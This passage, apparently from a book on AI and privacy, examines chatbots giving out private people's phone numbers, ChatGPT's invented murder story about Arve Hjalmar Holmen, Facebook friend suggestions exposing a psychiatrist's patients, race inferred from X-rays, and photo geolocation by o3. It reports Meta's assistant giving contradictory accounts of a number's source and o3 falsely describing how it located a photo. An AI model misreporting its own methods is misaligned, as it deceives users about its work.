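| A buyer asks about the bike while the advertisement is current | Nothing revealed | Little lost | Appropriate |
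| Years later, someone asks for her number by name, and the post is deep in an old thread | Nothing revealed | Much lost | Inappropriate |
| Years later, someone asks for her number by name, and the post is the first search result | Nothing revealed | Little lost | Inappropriate |
| A customer asks for the repair desk, and an outdated directory lists her number | Nothing revealed | Little lost | Unclear |

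The third request shows the difference between the two tests most clearly. Anyone could already find the number in seconds, so the chatbot could not make it any less obscure. But she had shared it with people who might buy a bike, and the bike is gone. Her number is now being used to answer a different question for a different kind of recipient, whether or not she has a legal right to have the post removed.

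Neither test works well for the fourth request. The directory published the number so that customers could reach the shop, and the chatbot used it for that purpose. The customer learns nothing about the woman except that she answers the phone, and her complaint is about the unwanted calls.

Contextual integrity also depends on people agreeing about norms, which they often don't. Novak argues that the phone book shows how far attitudes have shifted, since a phone number was once ordinary public information and is now a closely guarded secret. But a phone book covered only one city, and looking up a name was far easier than finding everyone at an address. Grok answers users anywhere, and in Futurism's test it also supplied relatives' addresses.

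Novak's old number is harder to judge. He gave it to a government agency in a records request, presumably so that officials could reply. The request later became a public document under a system meant to let citizens see how the government works. Supporters of open records could argue that anyone may read and repeat all of it. By Nissenbaum's test, it would be appropriate to publish the request to show what a journalist had asked the agency, but not to use it ten years later to tell a stranger where Novak lived.

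## Invented contact details and stories that reach real people

Futurism and Novak asked chatbots about people by name. Other users, like the customer in the bicycle-shop example, have asked for a company's phone number and received a private person's instead.

In June 2025 The Guardian reported that Barry Smethurst, a record shop worker in the UK whose morning train had not arrived, had asked the AI assistant in Meta's messaging app WhatsApp for a contact number for the train company TransPennine Express. The assistant gave him the number of James Gray, a property executive. *To avoid admitting ignorance, Meta AI says man's number is a company helpline* (Belanger, 2025) reports that when Smethurst asked why, the assistant agreed that it should not have shared the number, then described it as generated "based on patterns", and later as fictional and not "associated with anyone". It also denied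 having taken the number from a database. The number was Gray's, so the claim that it belonged to nobody was wrong. The assistant's other statements are weak evidence of where the number came from, as is any chatbot's explanation of its sources.

A Meta spokesperson pointed out that Gray's number was on his business website and shared its first five digits with TransPennine Express's customer service number. The spokesperson added that Meta trains its AI on licensed and public data, not on private conversations or the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp.

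A model could switch from one such number to the other because it writes them a few digits at a time. Suppose it memorised both in training and has just written the five digits they share. The helpline's next digit might have a probability of 0.6 and Gray's 0.3. If sampling picks Gray's digit, the text now matches only his number, and the model will probably complete it.

The shared digits are also consistent with the model having invented part of the number. UK mobile numbers have eleven digits, so a model that reproduced only the first five would have to generate the other six, which have a million possible combinations. If most of those numbers were in use, the result would probably reach somebody, and keeping a number off the internet would not protect its owner. Belanger points out that Meta's statement does not rule out a partly invented number.

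The number's appearance on Gray's website is evidence that the model did not invent it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how people found him. Suppose one UK mobile number in 50 is on a public website. An invented number would have a 2% chance of being on one, while a number copied from the web would certainly be on one. Finding the number online would therefore multiply the odds that the model copied it by 50. But if Smethurst or the reporters identified Gray by searching for the number, the website would be much weaker evidence, because a search would not have led them to the owner of an invented number that was unlisted.

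Gray had received no calls because of the mistake, so the only known output is the one Smethurst saw. One answer isn't enough to tell whether the assistant had memorised the number or fetched it from the website.

### A number posted once, in 2015

In a similar case in March 2026, Google's Gemini gave out Daniel Abraham's phone number as the support line for a payment app. The number had appeared online once, in 2015. Eileen Guo reported this in MIT Technology Review in May 2026, in the article that also covered work by the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab.

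Models seldom reproduce a phone number that appears only once in their training data, as the Enron experiments showed. But even a low rate could affect many people. The Pile contains roughly 278,000 North American phone numbers, so a model that could reproduce 1% of them could reveal about 2,780. Other websites may also have copied the 2015 page, so the phone number on it could have appeared in the training data many times.

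Abraham's old post is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because many people have put their number online. If one person in three has done so, an invented number that reaches somebody has a one-in-three chance of reaching a person who can find such a post. The post would then multiply the odds that the number was copied by only three.

Gemini can also search the web, so it may have fetched the 2015 page if it was still online. Unless that page mentioned a payment app, neither memorisation nor retrieval explains why Gemini connected the number with one. But models use memorised numbers in the wrong context, as the laboratory chatbot did with rare numbers. Comparing Abraham's number with the app's real support line would show whether confusion between similar numbers is plausible here too.

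### One engineer and many businesses

*El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono...* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), an El País report that La Nación also carried, describes how strangers began repeatedly contacting Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer. In August 2026 an angry woman wrote to him on WhatsApp to demand a refund for an eight-day-old online pharmacy order. When he replied that he was a private individual, she apologised and sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a fast version of Google's model, gave his number as the pharmacy's.

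Another woman asked Fernando the price of a laser treatment for menopause symptoms. A man wanted a used mountain bike and gave his height and budget. Others asked about a mango order in Toledo and where to get a car cleaned. A Russian looking for work as a cook thought he was writing to a restaurant, because ChatGPT had given him Fernando's number beside some Cyrillic text. Fernando received at least eight such calls and messages between August and October. When he could confirm the source, it was nearly always Gemini Flash.

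The wrong answers also exposed the people who relied on them. The woman who asked about the laser treatment revealed a medical matter to a stranger, along with her name and profile photograph. She sent the information herself, believing she was writing to a clinic, and no chatbot had disclosed anything about her.

Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), the AI safety researcher Linda Petrini thinks it may have appeared on business pages and entered the systems' data from there. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggested that the models may have generated it without any business listing, since the digits they produce are not perfectly random. Google said the answers may have been a hallucination, which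 is compatible with both explanations because a false statement is a hallucination whether the model generated the digits itself or reproduced them from an unrelated page.

An ordinary Google search for the number found nothing. This makes it less likely that the assistant retrieved the number from the web, since the page would still have to be online. The assistant could still have memorised the number, because its training data might include a page that disappeared years ago.

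Retrieval causes some wrong helpline numbers. Rueda (2026), in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, quotes Petrini on cases where Google's AI summaries showed fake customer service numbers that scammers had planted online. In such cases, anyone can find the page with the false number.

Rueda attributes Fernando's case to memorisation, in which a model trained on an old advertisement or directory with a number near a word such as "pharmacy" later gives that number to someone looking for a pharmacy. But nobody has established why the models gave out Fernando's number, as Elia (2026) notes in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular*. The variety of businesses is also hard to explain this way, since a former pharmacy's number would account for the first message but not the mangoes, the mountain bike or the restaurant. A placeholder number that web designers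 had left on many small shops' sites would explain more of the messages, though there is no evidence that Fernando's was one.

### How likely is a chance match?

Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7, so there can be at most 200 million. Spain's numbering plan limits ordinary mobile phones to numbers starting with 6 or with 71 to 74, which lowers the maximum to 140 million. If 60 million of these are in use, an invented number in this range has a 43% chance of reaching somebody, and two different invented numbers have a 67% chance of reaching at least one person. One call from a confused customer is therefore easy to explain by chance.

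Suppose a model invents phone numbers from the full 200 million, all equally likely. The first repeat comes surprisingly early, because each new number can match any of the earlier ones. After 17,000 inventions there are about 144 million pairs, each with a 1 in 200 million chance of matching, so the chance of at least one match is about 51%.

It takes far longer for one number to come up eight times. After 70 million invented numbers, each of the 200 million numbers has come up 0.35 times on average, and the probability that any given one has come up at least eight times is about four in a billion. The expected count of numbers that have come up that often is therefore 0.8.

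The table shows how many inventions are needed for an even chance of each event if all numbers are equally likely.

| Event | 200 million numbers | 140 million numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Any number comes up twice | 17,000 | 14,000 |
| Any number comes up eight times | 70 million | 50 million |
| A number chosen in advance comes up eight times | 1.5 billion | 1.1 billion |

Fernando's case belongs in the second row rather than the third, because nobody chose his number in advance. A journalist noticed him because of the calls, and could have written the same report about anyone else who received such calls. The second row requires about 20 times fewer invented numbers than the third, but that is still 50 million in three months, or more than 500,000 a day, counting only Spanish mobile numbers. At 10,000 a day, the chance that any number would come up eight times is less than one in a trillion.

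Chatbots may have invented Fernando's number fewer than eight times, because Fernando could not trace all eight contacts to a chatbot and some people may have found the number elsewhere. The models may also have given it out far more than eight times, since many users who receive a wrong number never call it.

Selective reporting matters more for single mistakes such as the one involving Gray. If assistants give out thousands of wrong numbers a day, a few will happen to resemble the right number or belong to someone with a website. People notice those cases and reporters write about them, while invented numbers that are not in use go unreported.

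### What changes if some numbers are more likely than others

The figures in the table depend on all numbers being equally likely, and Hernández-Orallo argues that they are not. Even a modest preference for certain digits has a large effect because it multiplies at each position. Suppose a model starts with 6 and then, at each of the other eight positions, gives one favourite digit a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1. The number made up of all the favourites then has a probability of 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000, instead of 1 in 100 million. The chance of eight hits on that number becomes even after about 120,000 inventions, or roughly 1,300 a day for three months.

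Models repeat their inventions when they write fiction. Qué!'s *La IA siempre inventa los mismos nombres falsos* (2026) describes Elena Vaquez and Marcus Chen as names that chatbots keep making up. Genbeta's *¿Quién es Elías, el farero?* (2026) describes a lighthouse keeper called Elías who often appears when people ask a model for a story. A name's associations can make it suit a particular kind of story, but it is unclear whether any nine-digit number has a similar advantage. The most obvious candidates are patterned numbers, such as those with digits in ascending order. Only people who know Fernando's number can judge whether it is patterned.

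If Fernando gets these calls because the model produces some numbers more often than others, other people should have the same problem. Suppose there are 1,000 such numbers, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the model invented 800,000 numbers, each of the 1,000 would appear eight times on average. With 43% of numbers in use, about 430 people would be getting calls like Fernando's. Most might never discover the cause. Fernando learned it only because a customer sent him a screenshot.

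Invention alone does not easily explain the ChatGPT answer. Google and OpenAI train their models separately, so both would have had to invent the same nine digits. The match would be less surprising if both models had learned the number from the same web pages. This is only one answer, but together with the variety of businesses, it makes a combination of memorisation and invention the most plausible explanation. The models may have memorised the number and given it when they had no number for the business in question.

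Google and OpenAI could test this by turning off web search and asking their models for the phone numbers of shops that do not exist. If the models repeatedly gave Fernando's number, they would be using it as a default. The companies could then search their training data for the number. Memorisation would be the better explanation if it appeared there near business contact details. If it was absent, the models must have generated it, even if they gave it repeatedly.

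### The false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

An invented story can also contain details that fit a real person. In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It placed the deaths in Trondheim in December 2020 and said the dead boys were seven and ten. The crimes were invented, but Holmen did have three sons and Trondheim was his home town. He told the BBC that the ages were also roughly right.

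The Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint about the answer with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, on 20 March 2025. It argued that OpenAI had broken the European data protection rule that personal data must be accurate, and that warning users about possible mistakes did not excuse this. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust the model. Holmen said it scared him most that somebody could read the story and believe it.

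OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained web search, which made it more accurate. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb objected that the false information might remain in the model. Web search does not change the weights, so a correct answer with search on doesn't show that the false information is gone.

ChatGPT could have produced the true details without having memorised anything about Holmen's family. A story about a man who killed his children almost has to include their number, sex and ages, and a town. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so it is an obvious choice for a man with a Norwegian name.

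A rough calculation shows how often such a guess could be right. Suppose one Norwegian father in five has three children, one in eight of those has only sons, and one in 25 lives in Trondheim. If these facts are independent, about one father in 1,000 fits the description. If ChatGPT invents families and home towns for 100,000 people who ask about themselves, and each invention is about as likely to be right, it will get the number of children, their sex and the town all correct for about 100 of them. Most of the stories will be harmless and soon forgotten. One that accuses a father of murder is much more likely to lead to a complaint, especially if it includes true details.

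The ages are weaker evidence than they seem, because "roughly right" can cover several years. The false details matter too, since even if ChatGPT drew on a document about Holmen's family, that document would not have contained the murders, the trial or the sentence.

The answer could instead have come from a story about someone else. A noyb spokesperson told TechCrunch that the organisation had searched newspaper archives for such a story and found none. This makes a simple mix-up less likely, but the model could still have combined parts of several crime reports.

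The true details could also have come from the context. ChatGPT could have known the town if it had received Holmen's approximate location, and the family details if he had mentioned his sons in an earlier chat that the product had saved. Asking the question from a new account in another town would have tested both possibilities.

OpenAI could still test the 2024 model if it has kept a copy. It would need to ask about Holmen many times, with web search off and no account details, and then ask the same question about invented Norwegian names. The answers about invented names would show how often the model produces three sons and Trondheim when it has no stored information about the person, much as the unplanted numbers provide a baseline in a canary test. If Holmen's name produced these details far more often, the model had probably stored something about him. If the rates were similar, the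 match was probably luck.

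## Places, traits and relationships inferred from ordinary data

ChatGPT placed Arve Hjalmar Holmen's family in Trondheim, possibly based only on his Norwegian name. A name is an obvious hint about where someone lives, but other systems have inferred facts about real people and places from data that hardly anyone expected to contain them, such as a list of phone contacts or a chest X-ray.

### A circuit that picked up radio waves

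An electronics experiment that involved no personal data shows how this can happen. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to make an *oscillator*, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, a part that stores and releases electric charge. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell used a search program to look for a circuit without them.

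The program controlled a board with ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches that could connect them in a huge number of ways. It tried a set of switch settings as real circuits, then measured and scored each circuit's output. It combined parts of the best settings to make the next set, and repeated the process. Engineers call this a *genetic algorithm*. Like the training of a chatbot, it improves a score without anyone specifying how, though it has no weights and learns no language.

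Part of the score rewarded a frequency that was steady and close to 25 kHz. The program took 20 readings and multiplied this part of the score by the lowest frequency divided by the highest, so a circuit that wandered between 20 and 25 kHz lost a fifth of those points. The rest of the score rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. Layzell added the reward for strong output because ten transistors are extremely unlikely to start oscillating by chance, and his early trials, which rewarded only oscillation, had given the search nothing to build on.

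Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some circuits scored well without oscillating. An oscilloscope, which displays a signal over time, showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The program had measured the signal for only two milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and the signal had stayed steady for that long. The circuits seem to have been amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory.

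These circuits used the printed metal tracks on the board as a radio aerial. The tracks were connected to an open switch, which let almost no current through. The output voltage of many circuits also rose when someone brought a hand close, which confirmed that the input was sensitive enough to pick up very weak signals.

Layzell had meant the tracks to carry current, the switches to direct it, and the computers to serve only as laboratory equipment. But the program tested physical circuits, so anything in the room that affected a circuit's output could affect its score. Bird and Layzell point out that this could hardly have happened in a simulation, where the programmer decides in advance what a circuit can sense. A model trained on real data is similar to the physical circuits, because its developers choose the data but can't list everything the data reveals.

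### Patients suggested to each other on Facebook

Facebook's People You May Know, launched in 2008, shows users people they might want to add as friends. In the summer of 2015 it began suggesting a psychiatrist's patients to her. The journalist Kashmir Hill, who calls the psychiatrist Lisa, reported this in Splinter's *Facebook recommended that this psychiatrist's patients friend each other* (2016). Lisa rarely used Facebook, had not added any patients as friends and had not shared her phone contacts.

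One of her patients, a snowboarder in his thirties, then showed her his own suggestions. Facebook usually offered him people his own age, but now the list included a 70-year-old man with a walker and someone with cerebral palsy. He guessed that they were her patients. Lisa recognised some of them but couldn't tell him without breaching their privacy. Another patient learned the full name of someone she recognised from the office lift when Facebook suggested that person to her. Lisa's patients included people with HIV and people who had attempted suicide.

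Hill guessed that the link came from Lisa's phone number. Such recommendation systems rely heavily on what LinkedIn calls *triangle-closing*, the inference that if Alice knows Bob and Bob knows Carol, Alice may know Carol. Facebook can find these triangles in contact lists as well as friend lists. When a user lets the app read their phone's contacts, Facebook receives the numbers of people who never agreed to share them. It attaches those numbers to their owners' accounts as contact information the owners can't see, according to Hill's 2018 history of the feature in Gizmodo.

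Suppose ten patients of Lisa, a psychiatrist, have her number in their phones and upload their contacts. None of them has another patient's number, and Lisa uploads nothing. Every pair of patients still has a contact in common, so 45 pairs could be suggested to each other. With 100 patients, there would be 4,950 pairs. A shared contact is usually a friend or colleague who might well have introduced the two people, but patients may want to keep private why they have a psychiatrist's number.

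Facebook had been given the number but, as far as anyone knows, not the relationship between the patients. It suggested only that they might know each other. The snowboarder inferred the medical connection himself, from the walker and from knowing whose patient he was.

Hill's explanation remains unproven because Lisa could not put her in touch with the patients. The spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2016) would neither confirm nor deny it, and said Facebook could not explain a suggestion without more information from the people involved. A simple test would have been to ask whether patients who had never uploaded their contacts, and whose numbers were not in anyone else's contacts, also got such suggestions.

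Facebook could have suggested the person from the lift by chance. Hill later saved her own suggestions for a summer and describes the results in Gizmodo's *Facebook Figured Out My Family Secrets, And It Won't Tell Me How*. Facebook showed her about 160 people a day and more than 1,400 in all, and she knew about 15% of them. If a town has 20,000 adults and 100 of them see the same psychiatrist, 160 random suggestions from the town would include 0.8 fellow patients on average. The sudden change in the snowboarder's list is harder to explain by chance.

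One of Hill's 1,400 suggestions was Rebecca Porter, an older woman in Ohio with whom she had no Facebook friends in common. Porter was the wife of Hill's biological grandfather's brother. Hill had never met that side of her family, and none of the relatives who connected the two women used Facebook. She later found that her stepmother, who was her Facebook friend, and Porter both had contact details for another member of the Porter family. If Facebook used that shared contact to make the suggestion, it can link two people through someone who has no account.

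The feature has exposed other hidden relationships. In 2010 it suggested a stranger to a woman in Washington state. The stranger's profile photo showed her with the woman's estranged husband, beside a wedding cake. He was still married to the woman, and the authorities charged him with bigamy. Gizmodo's *How Facebook Outs Sex Workers* describes a woman who used a different name, email address and phone number for sex work and had given Facebook none of them. Facebook still suggested some of her regular clients to her. Hill's explanation for the psychiatrist's patients fits this case less well, because the clients would normally have had only her work number, which Facebook could not connect with her account.

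### Facebook's answers

Facebook has said that it uses more than 100 signals to make friend suggestions and that no single signal is enough to produce one. For two people who live in the same small town, a shared contact could still be the additional signal that produces a suggestion.

In 2016, Facebook gave three different accounts within a short time of whether it used location to recommend people to its users. A father had attended a meeting for parents of suicidal teenagers, and Facebook then recommended another parent who was there, although they had not exchanged contact details. Sophos News' *Is Facebook's People You May Know putting users at risk?* (2016) recounts that Facebook first suggested it used location when two people also had something else in common, then said it did not use location at all, and finally said it had done so only in a test in late 2015. Facebook said the test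 worked at the level of cities, which would not have picked out two people in the same room.

Facebook also denied using data brokers or information from other companies' apps. According to Gizmodo, it had tested whether records of users' calls and texts improved the suggestions, but said it never launched a version that used them. Some of its answers were wrong. A spokesperson told Hill about a setting that would keep users out of other people's suggestions, but withdrew the claim the next day because most users did not have the setting and it did not work for those who did. Hill concluded in Gizmodo that Facebook was confused about how the feature worked. Its denials are therefore weaker evidence than they would be from a company that could trace each suggestion.

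After the report about sex workers, a spokesperson wrote, "We fell short here, and we will do better." But the company refused to let people opt out, because it did not think users would find an opt-out useful.

Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, updated in December 2024, lists some of the signals the system uses. The system ranks profiles mainly by how likely the user is to send a friend request and how likely the other person is to accept. One signal is whether the suggested person has uploaded the user's contact details. This confirms that other people's uploads affect what a user sees, though it does not confirm Hill's proposed indirect link, in which two people are connected only through a third person's number.

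Facebook's engineers had foreseen that such links could cause trouble. A person familiar with the team's early work told Hill that the team had one golden rule, "Don't suggest the mistress to the wife", and at first avoided suggesting people linked only by two steps through a contact list. The great-aunt's case led Hill to suspect that Facebook had dropped this restriction.

### Race read from X-rays

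Radiologists have widely assumed that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested this on three collections of chest X-rays from American hospitals, with about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. They trained standard image-recognition models to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, then tested them on X-rays not used in training.

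The researchers measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC). For Black patients, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than it gives a randomly chosen patient from the other groups. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The models scored between 0.94 and 0.99. On X-rays from a different collection, the AUC for Black patients was still between 0.96 and 0.98. Similar models had an AUC of 0.92 on neck X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

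These models were not products, and the researchers had deliberately trained them to predict race, but it was surprising that this worked. If a model trained to find pneumonia can detect the same information, it may treat patients differently by race even if it was never given their race.

The researchers then tested whether physical traits that differ on average between racial groups could explain the result. They first gave models only data on those traits.

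| What the model used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, reduced | 0.94–0.96 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build combined | 0.64–0.65 |
| Average brightness of different tissues | 0.50 |

Reducing the brightest areas made little difference, so the cue was not confined to dense bone. None of the other information worked nearly as well as the X-ray. The models also did about as well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease. However, when the researchers trained a model on data in which diseases were equally common in each group, its AUC fell to 0.75. Disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest, or the balanced data may have been too limited to train a good model.

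The researchers also failed to isolate the cue by degrading the images. They filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine detail, until the radiologists among them could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, and the model still performed well. It did better than chance even on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels. It usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, and no particular part was essential, so the cue, or several cues together, must be spread across the image.

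### Could the model have recognised the scanner?

Hospitals may scan some groups of patients differently. If Black patients more often arrived through the emergency department, for instance, they might more often be X-rayed on a portable machine, and a model could learn to recognise the machine.

A single difference of this kind would have to be extreme to produce an AUC of 0.97. Suppose a hospital uses the portable machine for 80% of its Black patients and 20% of its other patients. A model that detects only the machine would have an AUC of 0.80. For an AUC of 0.97, those figures would have to be about 97% and 3%. But many smaller differences in positioning, exposure and image processing could together produce the same AUC, and they would be much harder to notice.

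Gichoya and colleagues tested models on data from a single type of equipment and a single hospital, and the models could still predict patients' race. In two of the three large collections, all patients had gone through the same locations and procedures, "presumably independently of race". But staff using the same machine still adjust its settings and the patient's position, and those adjustments could differ by race. The models' success on other hospitals' X-rays is better evidence that they weren't relying on one hospital's practices, but it would not rule out a practice that American hospitals share.

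Other studies have found much weaker results. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work by Jabbour and colleagues on 1,296 patients, in which the AUC was only 0.66. They suggest that the training method was responsible, since the models had first learned from other collections, but they could not check this without the data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other hospitals. They predicted race less well, and this ability did not carry over to other hospitals. The models seemed to predict race indirectly, by predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data.

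The ultrasound result shows that similar models can appear to recognise race for different reasons. It does not refute the X-ray result, because the two kinds of scan show different things. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found that models can also learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, without images.

Gichoya and colleagues point to earlier studies in which X-ray models more often missed disease in Black patients, and conclude of models' ability to learn race that they "appear to make use of this capability". But they did not measure differences in diagnosis themselves. Showing that one model can learn race and that another performs unequally by race does not establish that using racial cues causes the unequal performance.

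### Where was this photograph taken?

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that can crop and enlarge parts of a picture while it reasons. Users soon found that it could often work out where a photograph was taken, and many began testing it on their own pictures.

In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) describes testing o3 on a photograph he took from an outside table at a bar near his home in El Granada, a small town on the California coast. The photograph showed a house with a white fence, some vehicles and a hill, but no landmark. Over nearly seven minutes, o3 cropped it 25 times and identified a Californian number plate, poppies, an olive tree and low pastel cottages. Its first guess was Cambria, about 200 miles away, and its second, "Half Moon Bay–El Granada", was correct.

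The model could have got the answer without recognising anything in the picture. Phones often store GPS coordinates in a photograph's file as *EXIF data*. Willison argued that o3 had not used them, because it would have named El Granada first if it had. He had also switched off ChatGPT's memory. He found out only afterwards that o3 had been given his approximate location, Half Moon Bay, which is next to El Granada. The wrong first guess suggests that o3 was not relying on the location either, but it could have helped with the second guess.

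Willison therefore tried photographs from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, thousands of miles from his home. He used screenshots, which omit the original coordinates, and o3 still gave convincing answers. Withholding his location did change the answer from Google's Gemini. The ordinary app cited El Granada as the user's current location. When Willison used Gemini 2.5 Pro through a direct connection, it confidently named a restaurant in Cayucos, another town far down the coast.

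Sam Patterson, a strong player of the online game GeoGuessr, went further and supplied false coordinates. In GeoGuessr, players look at street-level pictures and mark the location on a map, scoring more points the closer they get. Willison (2025), in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, reports that o3 narrowly beat Patterson on total points over five rounds, although it was closer in only two of them. Five rounds are too few to show which of them is better.

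Patterson added false GPS tags to pictures and reminded o3 to read them. One set pointed to suburban Bangkok, but o3 replied that the scene was obviously in the coffee-growing Andes and that the tags must be wrong. If it had been copying locations from the file, it would have answered Bangkok. However, another user reported a case in which o3 did read correct tags and then gave a false account of how it had found the place, although its written reasoning showed that it had read them.

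OpenAI told TechCrunch that month that visual reasoning made its models more helpful for tasks such as identifying locations in an emergency, and that it had trained them to refuse requests for private information. By this account, OpenAI meant the models to work out where a picture was taken but not to find a stranger's home, although the model uses the same clues for both. TechCrunch also found that GPT-4o, released a year earlier, usually gave the same answer as o3. The ability had probably been available for months before o3's visible cropping and zooming drew attention to it.

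### How accurate the models are

Public tests like these favour striking successes. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured the ability more systematically by testing 13 models on 500 photographs that its researchers took with iPhones in and around six Californian cities. Because the photographs were new, the models could not have memorised them. Many were staged to resemble pictures that people post online, including selfies, and some contained strong clues such as house numbers.

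The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the true location, the distance at which Californian law treats a location as "precise". A circle with that radius covers about one square kilometre, which is small enough to identify a neighbourhood but usually not a house. The models designed to reason before answering were correct on their first guess 11.6% of the time on average, and 15.0% of the time with three guesses. GPT-5 was correct 22.0% of the time with three guesses.

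Luck explains almost none of these figures, though they may sound low. Even for a picture known to come from Los Angeles, a random guess within the city limits would be close enough only about once in 1,200 tries. The researchers also gave the task to 268 people who had little experience of it and could search the web. Excluding the Claude models, which seldom gave an address, the reasoning models were about twice as accurate as the people. These models did worse on pictures taken in or beside a home than on selfies in public places, and worst when the main clue was a reflection.

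Photographs from California may be easier for a model to locate than most, because American places appear often in training data. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, used 525 outdoor pictures from six world regions and removed any that showed famous landmarks or directly identified the place. They asked a model first to list the clues in a picture, then to narrow down the location step by step.

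| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.0% | 48.4% |

Each picture cost less than 20 cents to analyse. Both models are smaller and cheaper than the companies' strongest models, which may well do better. But the step-by-step method was designed to get good results, so an ordinary user who just asks "where is this?" might get worse ones.

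A model might also have remembered some of the locations, since all but 46 of the pictures came from existing collections and could have been in its training data together with their locations. Shi and colleagues provide evidence against this as the main explanation. They developed a technique to protect photographs that keeps the general scene but alters a few small details to suggest somewhere else. With these changes, the share that Gemini located within a kilometre fell from 25.7% to 3.8%, and the typical error grew from tens of kilometres to more than 1,000. Such small changes should have affected a model less if it had simply memorised a picture's location than if it had inferred the location from details in the picture.

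### A real signal or an accident of the data

Layzell's circuits detected real radio waves from computers that happened to be running nearby. The waves stayed steady just long enough for the circuits to earn a good score as oscillators, though a true oscillator would also have worked in another room, away from those computers.

Layzell's circuits had other accidental dependencies. Some that did oscillate stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, apparently because they were sensitive to tiny changes in the power supply. In his earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that measured them.

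Developers can test a model in the same way, by changing the circumstances while keeping the fact it is supposed to detect. A model that infers race from something in the body should still work at another hospital, while one that relies on a local habit of the X-ray department should fail. The chest X-ray models passed this test and the heart ultrasound models did not. Passing is more convincing when the circumstances change more. Three collections from American hospitals differ in many ways, but probably less than a hospital in Atlanta differs from one in Lagos.

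With photographs, there is no sharp line between the two. Shi and colleagues found that broad features such as landscape mostly help a model find the right region, while a precise answer depends more on small, distinctive details. Hills last for millions of years, but a model that recognises a town by its green litter bins is using a real clue that will lead to mistakes once the council replaces them with blue ones. Pictures from a mapping service can also contain clues that have nothing to do with the place itself, such as the type of camera used in each country. A model that relied on these would do well at GeoGuessr but badly on a phone photograph, so the Californian pictures are a better test of the danger to ordinary users.

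People You May Know raises a different problem. If Hill is right, the shared phone number was a reliable sign that the patients had something in common, and it would have worked equally well in another town. But Facebook trained the system to predict friend requests, so it treated a shared psychiatrist, like a shared friend, as evidence of friendship.

An accidental clue can reveal as much about a person as a lasting one. If a hospital X-rayed nearly all its Black patients on one machine, a model that recognised the machine would identify their race correctly, and could treat them differently because of it, until the hospital replaced the machine.

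## Naming the author of an unsigned text

An unsigned text can also reveal its author through its spelling, favourite phrases and assumptions about what readers know. *Stylometry*, the statistical study of writing style, has used these clues for decades, usually by comparing a disputed text with samples from each possible author. Since 2024, users have found that general-purpose language models can sometimes name a text's author from the text alone.

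### Why predicting the next word involves the writer

Suppose a story breaks off after "She walked". A British writer will probably continue with "towards the door" and an American with "toward the door". A model with no hint of the writer's nationality might give each spelling a probability of 0.5. If "colour" appeared earlier, the model can raise the probability of "towards" to 0.9.

Training penalises the model by log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If the model raises its probability for "towards" from 0.5 to 0.9, the penalty falls from 1 to about 0.15. One such reduction hardly matters, but a writer's profession, opinions and habits affect many of the words in a text, so over billions of examples, training favours weights that respond to these traits.

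Sometimes the next word a language model is trained to predict is the writer's name, because forums, magazines and blogs usually print it next to the text. If an essay is followed by "Posted by", a model that gives the right name a probability of 1 in 100,000 receives a penalty of 16.6 bits, and one that gives it 9 in 10 receives a penalty of 0.15 bits. Training to reduce this penalty can therefore lead the model to link a name with certain subjects and turns of phrase, even if nobody intended this.

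*Language Models Model Us* (2024) similarly argues that pre-training rewards a model for understanding authors "well enough to predict that text token by token".

### From a forum comment to Kelsey Piper's test

That study followed a report by a user called janus, who had shown that GPT-4's base model, the version before post-training, could identify the writer Gwern as the author of a 300-word comment, with 92% confidence. Gwern has published a great deal online, so the researchers asked what a model could tell about everyone else.

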